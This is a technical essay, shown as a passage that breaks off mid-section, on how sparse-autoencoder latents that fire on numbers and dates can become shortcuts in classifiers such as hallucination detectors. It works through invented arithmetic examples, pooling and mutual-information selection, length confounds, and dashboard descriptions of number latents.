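# Number and date features as shortcuts in classifiers built on sparse autoencoders

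## Sparse autoencoders, the classifiers built on them, and shortcuts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a language model's internal activations from a few active units out of many. Each unit is called a latent (or, in many papers, a feature), and many latents respond to something a person can name, such as legal wording, Korean text or a year. Because people can often interpret latents, researchers use them as inputs to classifiers that look for things like harmful requests or answers a model has made up. Some latents fire mainly on or just before numbers, dates, times or percentages. These number latents can mislead a classifier if numbers correlate with the label (the class it has to predict) in its training data but not elsewhere.

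Suppose a detector is trained to flag a language model's answer if it contains a statement that the documents given to the model do not support. In the training data, most of the invented statements included a year ("the firm opened in 1987") and most of the supported ones did not, so the detector learned to rely on a latent that activates on years. It works well on new answers from the same source. But when it is used on summaries of company histories, where nearly every correct answer includes a year, it flags nearly all of the correct answers. It also misses an invented founder if no year appears nearby.

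The case is hypothetical, but Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind, RAGLens, in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*. One of its most predictive latents fires before invented ages and release dates, and the paper treats that latent as real signal. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the latent is and how the detector came to use it.

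### From activations to latents

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, the list has 2,304 entries. The activation at a token depends only on that token and the tokens before it. A latent can therefore fire on the "of" in "at the age of", where the model is about to produce a number.

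Single entries are hard to read. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. Their suggested explanation is superposition: the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction that runs across many entries at once. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ entries into $m$ latent values, where $m$ is much larger than $n$:

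$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one column of $W_{dec}$ per latent:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the latent values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

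Without the penalty, a network this wide could memorise its inputs, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. A larger $\lambda$ drives more latents to zero and makes the reconstruction worse. It also shrinks the latents that stay active, which is one reason researchers developed newer designs. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE, the type used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the mean number of active latents per token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 160, about one in 460 of those latents is active on a given token.

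A latent fires on a token when its value there is above zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, uses the same convention. This cutoff discards some information. Xiong and colleagues got better detection from the values before the activation function than from those after it. The gap was large on one set of meeting summaries, where balanced accuracy was 0.69 with the earlier values and 0.56 with the later ones.

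The loss has no term for truth or for years, so a latent for years appears if a direction for years helps to rebuild activations. Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent. The reconstructions still explained 71% of the variance. If real models behave similarly, a common surface pattern like a four-digit year should get its own latent well before a rare relation like "this claim is missing from the source". This prediction is an inference, because the experiment used no text.

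### From latents to a verdict

An answer of $T$ tokens yields $T$ lists of latent values, and a classifier needs one. The common solution is max pooling, which keeps each latent's highest value over the text:

$$\bar{z}_k = \max_{1 \le t \le T} z_{t,k}$$

Suppose a year latent takes the values 0, 0, 5.2, 0 over four tokens. Its pooled value is 5.2, and stays 5.2 if the answer continues for another 500 tokens without a year. Pooling discards where the year appeared, how many years there were and which statement they belonged to. The classifier's input is roughly "a year occurs somewhere in this answer, and the latent fired this strongly on it".

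Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, sum each latent over all tokens and convert the sum to a binary value, while Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly read the latents at the last token only. The choice of method affects how much accidental detail a classifier can pick up. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers to detect requests related to bioweapons. Max pooling worked better on synthetic test prompts, but reading the last token worked better on prompts written by people. They are not sure why, but one of their guesses is that pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times more active latents per prompt, which makes it easier to overfit to the synthetic data. They studied latents in general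 and did not look at number latents specifically.

Next comes selection, since most of the tens of thousands of latents have nothing to do with the task. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the gap between their average value on positive and on negative training texts, and keep the top 16 or 128. Xiong and colleagues rank them by mutual information, which measures in bits how much the pooled value reveals about the label, and keep 1,000. They also derive what this score amounts to for a latent that fires rarely:

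$$I(\bar{z};\ell) \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T\,(p_1-p_0)^2}{\bar{p}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the label, $\pi$ is the share of positive texts, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the chances that the latent fires on a token of a positive or a negative text, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two. The derivation assumes that the latent rarely fires even once in a text and that tokens are independent given the label. The second assumption fits number latents poorly because digits come in clumps, as in "12 March 2016". Even so, the formula shows that a latent scores well whenever it fires at different rates under the two labels. Neither ranking accounts for why the rates differ, so a shortcut passes selection as easily as real signal does.

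The classifier that sits on top is a probe, and usually a plain one. Logistic regression gives each selected latent a fixed weight and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$P(\ell = 1) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_k w_k\,\bar{z}_k\Big)$$

The additive model in RAGLens replaces each product $w_k\bar{z}_k$ with a curve $f_k(\bar{z}_k)$ learned from the data, so a latent can have little effect on the score up to some value and a large effect beyond it. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, the additive model beat logistic regression and two more flexible methods. Both the additive model and logistic regression sum a separate contribution from each latent, so an analyst can see how each one affected the score. Classifiers built on SAEs are usually compared with a dense probe, which uses the raw activations directly.

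Because the imagined detector adds up each latent's contribution separately, it cannot express "there is a year *and* the documents do not contain it" unless a single latent already represents that combination. The detector computes its activations with the documents placed before the answer, so a latent could in principle activate on unsupported years and not on supported ones. Whether the number latents in real detectors do this is an empirical question, and most of the argument about them depends on it.

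### Counting the errors

For a detector of invented statements, a positive is an unsupported answer. The probe gives every answer a score, and someone sets a threshold above which the detector raises a flag. A false positive is a supported answer that it flags, and a false negative is an unsupported answer that it lets through. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

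$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of unsupported answers that the detector catches. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. A detector has lower precision on a set where unsupported answers are rarer, even if it flags the same share of supported answers and the same share of unsupported ones.

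AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to rank negatives above positives. AUC is convenient for comparing probes, but it can miss the failure in the opening case. If every company history contains a year, the year latent raises every score by a similar amount and barely changes their order. The other latents may then keep the AUC high even though almost every supported answer crosses the old threshold. A test for this kind of shortcut therefore also needs to count false positives at a fixed threshold.

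All of these measures need a target, and it is easy to switch targets without noticing. *SynthSAEBench* computes a single latent's precision and recall against the concept that best matches it. A latent that fires on every year and on nothing else would score perfectly against that target, but it could still be a poor predictor of whether an answer is supported.

### When a latent is a shortcut

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the correlation comes from chance or a third factor. Machine learning uses the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% relied on the causal meaning. In 44%, a correlation counted as spurious because it does not generalise to unseen data, and in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task. Other reasons were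 that a human would not use the correlation or that it does harm, and some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang also illustrate why the causal meaning suits prediction poorly. The tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, offers a formal definition: a spurious correlation is an association between a class label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. Read literally this is odd, since the attribute does predict the label in the training set, or no classifier would pick it up. The definition only works once somebody says for which texts the attribute fails to predict, and that is where the exact meaning lies. A latent is a shortcut latent for a label when

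- in the training population, the label is more (or less) common among texts on which the latent fires than among the rest;
- what the latent responds to is no part of what the label means;
- in some other population where people may use the classifier, that difference shrinks, disappears or reverses.

Whether a latent is spurious therefore depends on the task and the population of texts. A latent that fires on dates without error is the right feature for detecting whether a text gives a date. The same latent is a shortcut for detecting unsupported answers if dates and invention were correlated in training but are not in later texts. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a milder example from a classifier of news topics, a latent that fires on the first number of a sports score. This latent is fair evidence that an article is about sport, but not that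 the score is correct.

The third condition is open to dispute. Language models may well add specifics such as years when they make things up. If so, years would accompany fabrication in many populations, and the year latent would be a weak clue that works fairly well across them. Whether it is a shortcut then depends on which populations count, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify them. Researchers should name them, as Bricken and colleagues do for a latent in their bioweapons classifier that fires on instructions about academic formatting and pushes the verdict towards "harmless". They call the link a true correlation on the training data but a spurious one for a classifier that has to generalise.

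Failure on shifted data (test data that differ in source, task or form from the training data) does not prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut either. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Its best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it hardly responds to the phrase in other languages and does not fire on the French at all. The latent was entirely relevant to the task but did not cover the translated texts.

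### Faults that look like shortcuts

A latent can also have a wrong description even when it tracks something relevant to the task. The description is a short text, usually written by another language model from passages on which the latent fires. On the task of recognising places in Italy, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.989, so it evidently tracks Italian matters, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone removing latents whose descriptions sounded irrelevant would have removed this one.

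The same paper has a number latent for which the two problems are hard to tell apart. For headlines from the years of the Obama administration, the best single latent had an AUC of 0.782 and a description about strings of numbers with mathematical notation. The paper lists it as apparently spurious, which may be right. But if some of those strings are years, "2012" in a headline is legitimate evidence of when the headline appeared. Someone has to look at the headlines on which the latent fires to find out, because the description alone is not enough.

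The last fault is that a latent can have a correct description and still reflect only the statistics of tokens, not anything the model learned to compute. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models (an open family with up to 6.9 billion parameters in their tests) with random numbers and trained SAEs on the result. They had a language model describe the latents, then scored the descriptions on how well they picked out the tokens on which each latent fires. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores came close to those for the trained models. The latents of the random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but froze parts of the SAE at their random starting values. These SAEs scored nearly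 as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 when a few latents served as a probe.

Neither paper singles out number latents, but years and digits are obvious candidates because they are short, frequent and distinctive tokens. Such a latent does no harm in a classifier that checks whether a text gives a date, though a simple text search would do the same job. It is a serious limitation in a detector of unsupported answers, because a latent that depends only on the current token takes the same value on a 1987 copied from the documents and on a 1987 that the model invented. Any help it gives the detector must come from how often years appeared in supported and unsupported training answers.

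## How a number latent becomes a shortcut, in arithmetic

A small invented data set shows how well a detector can perform using only those frequencies. It has 1,000 training answers, 500 unsupported and 500 supported. Numbers occur in 400 of the unsupported answers and 100 of the supported ones. The detector's only input is a plain number latent that fires on every answer with a number and on no others. The detector flags an answer whenever the latent fires.

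The example ignores how strongly the latent fires. Some real classifiers do the same, and this need not hurt their performance much. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers whose inputs recorded only whether each latent fired did as well as the best version of a method that keeps only the strongest latents at each token.

The detector flags 400 unsupported answers and 100 supported ones, and it misses 100 unsupported answers. Accuracy, precision and recall are therefore all 80%. With a yes-or-no score many pairs of answers tie, and a tie counts as half in the AUC. If $r_1$ is the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags and $r_0$ the share of supported ones, then

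$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + r_1 - r_0}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.8 - 0.2}{2} = 0.8$$

These are respectable results for a detector that knows nothing about the documents.

### The same rule on new answers

Suppose instead that numbers occur in 400 of the 500 supported answers and 400 of the 500 unsupported ones, as they might in company histories. The detector still flags 400 unsupported answers and misses 100, but it also flags 400 supported ones. Accuracy falls to 50% and AUC to 0.5. Recall is still 80%, so a team that measured only recall would not notice the drop in accuracy.

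Precision can fall much further when unsupported answers are rare. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 new answers are unsupported and that numbers occur in 80% of both groups. The detector flags 80 unsupported answers and 720 supported ones, so its precision is 80 out of 800, or 10%, the same as flagging answers at random. If numbers still occurred in only 20% of supported answers, the detector would flag 80 unsupported and 180 supported answers, for a precision of 31%. Rarity alone therefore lowers precision from 80% to 31%, and losing the link between numbers and unsupported answers lowers it from 31% to 10%.

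Real data sets vary at least this much. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 answers from six language models, in which paid annotators marked the unsupported passages. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in the question-answering part, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contain such a passage, compared with 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. A detector that flags 80% of unsupported answers and 20% of supported ones would have a precision of 81% on the Llama answers and 16% on the GPT-4 answers, even if numbers were linked to unsupported passages equally strongly in both.

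Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives a reason to expect the link to break. The paper uses a toy model with the same structure, in which reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly. Each of the two usual pairs (pizza with praise, sushi with criticism) has probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and each unusual pair has probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. The invented training set fits this model exactly at $\alpha = 0.6$, with "contains a number" in place of pizza and "unsupported" in place of praise. A rule that relies on the link has an accuracy of $(1+\alpha)/2$, which is 80% at $\alpha = 0.6$, 50% at zero and 20% at $-0.6$. Eisenstein argues that such frequencies change between domains more readily than word meanings do, so it is easy to imagine a domain where $\alpha$ changes sign.

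Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment of a review unchanged, but replacing 1987 with 1988 can turn a supported answer into an unsupported one. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates spurious features that have no effect on the label from those that do affect it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Numbers seem to belong to this second kind. A detector trained to ignore numbers altogether would miss invented years, so it has to respond to whether the documents contain the number.

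### Comparing answers that all contain a number

We can test whether a latent does this by measuring its AUC on only the 500 training answers that contain a number, of which 400 are unsupported and 100 are supported. The plain number latent fires equally on all of them, so every pair of supported and unsupported answers ties and the AUC is 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading here, because flagging all 500 answers as unsupported would be right 80% of the time. The AUC is also 0.5 among the 500 answers without a number, where the latent never fires.

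The detector's AUC on the whole set is 0.8, and all of its advantage over guessing comes from pairs in which only one answer has a number. Pairing each of the 500 unsupported answers with each of the 500 supported ones gives 250,000 pairs. In 160,000 of them, only the unsupported answer has a number, and the detector ranks the pair correctly. In 10,000, only the supported answer has one, and the detector ranks the pair wrongly. The remaining 80,000 are ties, which count as half each and add 40,000. The total is 200,000 out of 250,000, or 0.8.

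Now suppose a latent detects unsupported numbers imperfectly. It fires on 60% of the unsupported answers that contain a number, 10% of the supported answers that contain one, and no answers without a number. Among answers that contain a number, its AUC is 0.75. If the 60% and 10% rates stay the same everywhere, it compares with the plain number latent as follows.

| Invented data | Plain number latent | Latent for unsupported numbers |
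|---|---|---|
| Training set, accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| Training answers with a number, AUC | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Numbers in 400 of each 500, accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| 100 unsupported in 1,000, numbers in 80% of both groups, precision | 10% | 40% |

The shortcut looks better on the training set as a whole. Only a comparison among answers that contain numbers can reveal the problem before the detector is used on new data. With real latents, this comparison should use the pooled value, not just whether the latent fired, because a latent could fire on every number but more strongly on unsupported ones.

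Giving the classifier both latents does not solve the problem either. Logistic regression on the training set can fit the three possible cases exactly. Answers are unsupported in 240 of 250 cases (96%) when both latents fire, 160 of 250 (64%) when only the plain latent fires, and 100 of 500 (20%) when neither fires. With the usual threshold of 50%, the classifier flags every answer that contains a number, so its decisions are the same as before, and its accuracy also drops to 50% when numbers become common in supported answers. Someone inspecting the weights could easily miss this, because the latent for unsupported numbers has the larger weight (2.6 against 2.0). The AUC falls a little less, from 0.84 to 0.66, but the latent for unsupported numbers would have reached 0.70 on its own.

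The example also shows what is awkward about a formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about choosing algorithms from measured properties of a problem. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}$$

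Under this definition, the spurious part adds information about the target beyond what the core part gives, but only in training. Let the latent for unsupported numbers be the core part. When that latent is inactive, a number raises the share of unsupported training answers from 20% to 64%, so the plain latent meets the condition for training. In the set where numbers occur in 400 of the 500 answers in each class, a number lowers that share from 50% to 31%. The strict definition requires the link to vanish outside training, but here it reverses. The plain latent therefore fails the definition, even though relying on it does more harm than if the link had vanished. The definition also depends on what else the detector can measure. If the core feature were perfect, the plain latent would add nothing in training and would not count as spurious.

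### Longer answers fire more latents

Numbers can go with unsupported answers even if a language model is no more likely to use a number when it invents something. Length is enough. Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. Under max pooling, it counts as active in a text of $T$ tokens if it fires at least once, which has probability

$$q = 1 - (1 - p)^T$$

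For $p = 0.01$, this probability is about 39% at 50 tokens and 87% at 200. If unsupported answers had 200 tokens and supported ones 50, with numbers equally dense in both, flagging on this latent would give an AUC of 0.74. Matching the 80% and 20% rates in the invented training set would require answers of about 160 and 22 tokens. The latent would not help distinguish unsupported from supported answers of the same length.

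Numbers in real text come in clumps, so the effect takes longer texts to appear. If the firing tokens come in runs of four, 200 tokens amount to about 50 independent chances, and the probability that the latent fires at least once drops from 87% to 39%. But with independent tokens, a latent with $p = 0.01$ fires somewhere in 99% of 500-token texts, so whether it fired carries almost no information. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports a similar problem with SAE latents in general. In its tests of how latents respond to other languages, scripts and wordings, max-pooled results saturated near 1.0, and only reading the last token cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines.

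The length effect matters only if unsupported answers differ in length from supported ones, and several studies suggest that they often do. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues found that longer answers contain more unsupported passages on average. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested answers from two open models on three sets of short factual questions, with another language model judging correctness. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone predicted them with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.73.

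However, the relation between answer length and hallucination varies with the type of question. For models that interpret chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.78 for detecting hallucinations from length alone across all questions, but 0.45 on targeted questions, where all answers are short. Even across all questions, the hallucination rate did not rise steadily with length. It was 59% in the shortest fifth of answers, 35% in the next fifth and 97% in the longest.

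These three studies show that length can predict the label, but none of them looked at SAE latents or at numbers specifically, so they don't show whether a given number latent tracks length. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one way to check. It compares each latent's average value on the longest and shortest tenth of human-written texts within a domain, takes the ten latents with the largest gaps, and keeps those that are in the top ten in every domain.

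Another check is to compare answers of similar length, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did for a detector called the Latent Critic. The share of outputs with hallucinations rose from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest, so length was informative. But the detector's AUC was between 0.955 and 0.980 within each quarter, where a detector that tracked only length would have lost most of its advantage. The AUC was 0.865 for the longest tenth, which had only 31 outputs. The comparison among answers that contain numbers follows the same procedure, with numbers in place of length, and a careful test of a number latent would control for both.

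### What mutual information rewards

To estimate the mutual information by which they rank latents, Xiong and colleagues sort each latent's pooled values into 50 bins and count how often each bin goes with each label. Only those counts enter the score. With a latent that either fires or does not, and $\pi$ for the share of unsupported answers, the mutual information is

$$I = h\big(\pi q_1 + (1-\pi) q_0\big) - \pi h(q_1) - (1-\pi) h(q_0)$$

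where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the chances that the latent fires at least once in an unsupported or a supported answer, and $h(u) = -u\log_2 u - (1-u)\log_2(1-u)$. In the invented training set the plain number latent scores 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. The latent for unsupported numbers scores 0.24, so the shortcut ranks higher. Both might well make a list of 1,000, in which case the ranking would not lose the better latent, but it would not keep the shortcut out either.

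Theorem 1 of the RAGLens paper gives the formula from the previous section, in which the score of a rarely firing latent grows with $T(p_1-p_0)^2/\bar{p}$. Xiong and colleagues prove it to justify max pooling. The theorem assumes that tokens are independent, that the latent fires rarely ($T\bar{p}$ far below 1), that all answers have the same length $T$, and that the distribution of the latent's value when it fires does not depend on the label. Under these assumptions, the score is positive exactly when the firing rates per token, $p_1$ and $p_0$, differ. The proof starts from whether the latent fired at all, which for a rare latent has a probability of roughly $Tp_1$ or $Tp_0$. Expanding the entropy expression above to second order then gives the formula. How strongly the latent fires adds information only when it fires more than once in a text, which rarely happens under these assumptions.

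Because the formula squares the difference in firing rates, a latent that fires less often on unsupported answers can score as high as one that fires more often. The formula does not use the documents, so a high score for any kind of latent is no reason to think that the difference is related to support.

Several of the assumptions also fit number latents badly. One is that firing is rare, but numbers are not rare in the invented answers. If those answers all have 100 tokens, $T\bar{p}$ is about 0.9, and the formula gives 0.37 bits when the correct value is 0.28. With the same firing rates at 400 tokens, it gives 1.5 bits, which is more than the label contains, while the correct value for whether the latent fired is 0.24. The proof also assumes a small gap between the firing rates. If a latent never fires on supported answers and the labels are balanced, the formula is 28% too low, however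 rare the firing is.

Equal length is a more serious restriction. The theorem gives a latent with $p = 0.01$ under both labels a score of zero, but if unsupported answers have 200 tokens and supported ones 50, the latent scores 0.18 bits. The assumption about values excludes one of the more interesting possibilities, a latent that fires on all numbers but more strongly on unsupported ones. None of this distorts the selection in RAGLens, since Xiong and colleagues estimate the score from data and not from the formula. But the theorem is little help in understanding number latents in answers of ordinary length.

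A difference in firing rates can also come from the mix of tasks. As *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains, a spurious correlation requires some factor that is informative about both the feature and the label in the training data. The task is plausibly such a factor in RAGTruth, where 68.6% of the business overviews written from structured data contain an unsupported passage but only 29.1% of the answers to questions do. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the overviews and 30% of the answers contain a number, whether or not the text is supported. If we combine the two tasks using their real counts, 73% of the unsupported texts and 49% of the supported ones contain a number. The number latent then gets a positive score, although it doesn't help separate supported from unsupported texts within either task.

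The same data may also contain a genuine link, since Niu and colleagues say that models often mishandled times and other attributes in the overviews. Mutual information combines the genuine link with the shortcut, so the score doesn't show how much each contributes.

More careful selection methods do not necessarily help. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, choose latents step by step, using conditional independence tests to check whether each latent adds anything to those already chosen. This should remove redundant copies of a number latent, but it would keep one copy in the invented example, where a number raises the share of unsupported answers from 20% to 64% even after accounting for the better latent. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits the expected share of false discoveries by comparing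 latents with synthetic copies. That guards against chance associations, but the plain number latent's link to the label in the training data is real.

Filtering latents by description has the same gap. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses a logistic regression on max-pooled latents to detect machine-written text. The classifier can be restricted to latents whose descriptions predict their activity with a correlation of at least 0.7, but an accurately described date latent would pass this filter.

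In the invented example, computing mutual information only over answers that contain a number gives the correct ranking. The plain number latent then scores 0 bits, and the latent for unsupported numbers scores 0.13 bits.

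## What inspection shows about latents that fire on numbers and dates

The example with invented data defines one latent that fires on every number and another that fires mostly on unsupported ones. The usual first step in finding out which of the two a real latent resembles is to look at texts on which it fires.

An inspector runs the language model and the SAE over a large sample of ordinary text and records the latent's value at every token. The inspector then reads the passages with the highest values, ideally along with some from the middle and bottom of the range and some where the latent stays at zero. A language model writes the description from a selection of these passages with the values marked. Many dashboards (web pages that collect all this for one latent) also list the next tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. Those lists show the latent's effect on the model's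 output, not where it fires, but they can be used to check the description.

The top passages are a tiny and unusual share of those a latent fires on. Neuronpedia, a public site with dashboards for many SAEs, lists a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens for a date latent in GPT-2 small, and the latent is active on 0.12% of tokens. That would be about 3,800 tokens, so the top twenty are roughly the strongest half percent. Even if all twenty are dates, the latent could still fire weakly on prices, football scores and page numbers. A classifier that records only whether a latent fired treats these weak activations the same as strong ones. Max pooling alone doesn't remove them, because in an answer without dates the highest value may well be a weak response to a price.

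### Four dashboards

GPT-3.5 Turbo described that GPT-2 latent as "dates written as month followed by year", while GPT-4o mini described it more broadly, as sequences of numbers that indicate dates or times. The descriptions are compatible, but they imply different behaviour on "12:45" or on a year with no month before it. The tokens the latent promotes most include 34, 999, 49, 38 and the percent sign. None is a month or a full year, and most look like the continuation of a number. This supports the broader description, and perhaps an even broader one that includes percentages. Someone who relied on "month followed by year" would underestimate how many answers the latent fires on.

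A second latent in the same SAE has descriptions that are harder to reconcile. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo describes it as dates in a specific format, and GPT-4o mini describes it as numerical values in statistical or quantitative information. The latent promotes the tokens "Posted", "WASHINGTON", "PROV", "DEN" and "PORT". The last three could be the beginnings of Providence, Denver and Portland, and American news stories often open with a city in capitals, so the latent may fire on the publication date at the top of an article, just before the story begins. If this guess from the promoted tokens is right, the latent would mostly indicate that a text comes from a news site. That could help a classifier a great deal on training data that mix news with other sources, but it would be a shortcut for almost any label except the source itself.

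The third case is a latent in Llama-3.1-8B, for which Neuronpedia has three descriptions. GPT-4o mini's is about dates and numerical data, Claude Sonnet 4.5's is about bylines that start with "By" and a name, and GPT-5's is about article metadata, including bylines, publication dates and credits. Neuronpedia lists the same method for all three, so the disagreement comes from the describing model, the passages it was given, or both. GPT-5's description would explain the other two, since a byline and a date often share a line. If so, the first description picked out dates because they usually appear near bylines. An analyst searching for date latents would have found this one under the first description but not under the second.

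The last example has only one description, the one most likely to mislead somebody building a hallucination detector. GPT-4o mini described a latent near the end of the same Llama model as "specific numbers and their context within factual statements". "Factual" presumably refers to the kind of sentence in which the numbers occur, like "the bridge has six lanes". The description is not evidence that the latent distinguishes true numbers from false ones. Neuronpedia also shows that the latent makes words like "sixth", "Five", "Seven" and "trio" less likely, which supports a connection with numbers but has no obvious connection with truth.

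These four latents fire on 0.07% to 0.36% of tokens, well below the 1% used earlier to illustrate the effect of length. If activations were independent across tokens, each latent would fire at least once in about 7% to 30% of 100-token texts. The activation rates come from general web text, though, and answers to factual questions may contain far more numbers.

### Reading the passages

Reading the activating texts is the only way to settle disagreements like these. Heap and colleagues print passages and descriptions for a random sample of latents in Pythia-6.9B, some from the trained model and some from copies with random weights. Several concern numbers, or appear to.

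| Weights and layer | Description, shortened | What the printed passages show | Score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 16 | Numbers used as identifiers in formal or technical texts | Street addresses, such as "Hallenbadweg 4, 8610 Uster" | 0.957 | 0.414 |
| Random, 8 | Quantities, measurements or percentages | The letters IFT, in DRIFT, GIFT, LIFT, NIFTY and FIFTY | 0.766 | 0.060 |
| Random, 8 | Four-digit numbers, typically the year 2009, and the ending "-ceiver" | "Receiver" and "transceiver" | 0.979 | 0.115 |
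| Random, 16 | A space, possibly before words that begin with "sp" | The digits 237, in four passages out of five | 0.875 | 0.075 |
| Random, 8 | The dollar sign in prices | The dollar sign, including one in a rapper's name | 0.937 | 0.001 |
| Random, 28 | "Old" as a sign of age | The letters "old", including those in Bartholdy and Euromold | 0.971 | 0.000 |

The score is an AUC. Another language model receives passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether the latent fires on those tokens.

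The description of the trained latent is too broad, since the passages suggest that the latent responds to numbers in addresses, not to identifiers in general. The description still scores 0.957, probably because most of the tokens the scoring model must reject aren't numbers. A harder test would use dates, prices and page numbers as negative examples, so that detecting a number wouldn't be enough, just as it isn't when comparing only answers that contain a number.

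The descriptions for the random networks fail in several ways. The latent described as firing on quantities responds to three letters, and FIFTY is the only match that is also a quantity. The "2009" description has the highest score in the table, yet none of its five printed passages contains 2009. The describing model may have seen more passages than these, in which case the latent might fire on both 2009 and "-ceiver", with the year missing from the top passages by chance. The score doesn't show which part of the description produced it. Latent 237 has the opposite error. It fires on the digits in a phone number, the number of a conference paper and a garbled Spanish accent, but its description contains nothing about numbers, so a search for number latents by description would miss it.

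The last row matters for detectors of invented ages. Its latent comes from an untrained network, which cannot have learned what an age is. The latent still fires on "44-year-old" and has a description related to age, but it also fires on "Bartholdy".

Heap and colleagues suggest a simple way to find latents that depend on only a few tokens. For each token $t$, let $p_t$ be its share of the latent's total activation over the top passages. The entropy is

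$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

and it is zero if all of the activation falls on a single token. In the trained models entropy tended to rise in later layers, but in the random ones it didn't. The address latent has a much higher entropy than the others in the table, which fits a latent that responds to different numbers in the same kind of position. High entropy isn't enough by itself, however. When Heap and colleagues fed a model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input, entropy was high everywhere and the descriptions scored near 0.5. The latents that most plausibly reflect something the model learned combine high entropy with a good description score. A plausible description alone is weak evidence.

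### Testing descriptions on passages the writer has not seen

Reading passages one latent at a time is slow, and it's easy to talk oneself into a pattern. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, automated a stricter test. The work uses an SAE with 65,536 latents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict, for example, whether a clinical trial will be completed or stop early. A language model proposes two short descriptions of a latent after reading six passages where it is active and six where it isn't. A second model then gets the descriptions alone, with twelve new passages, and has to pick out the six on which the latent is active. In practice the same DeepSeek model plays both parts, so the two may share blind spots. Shen measures success with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

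$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

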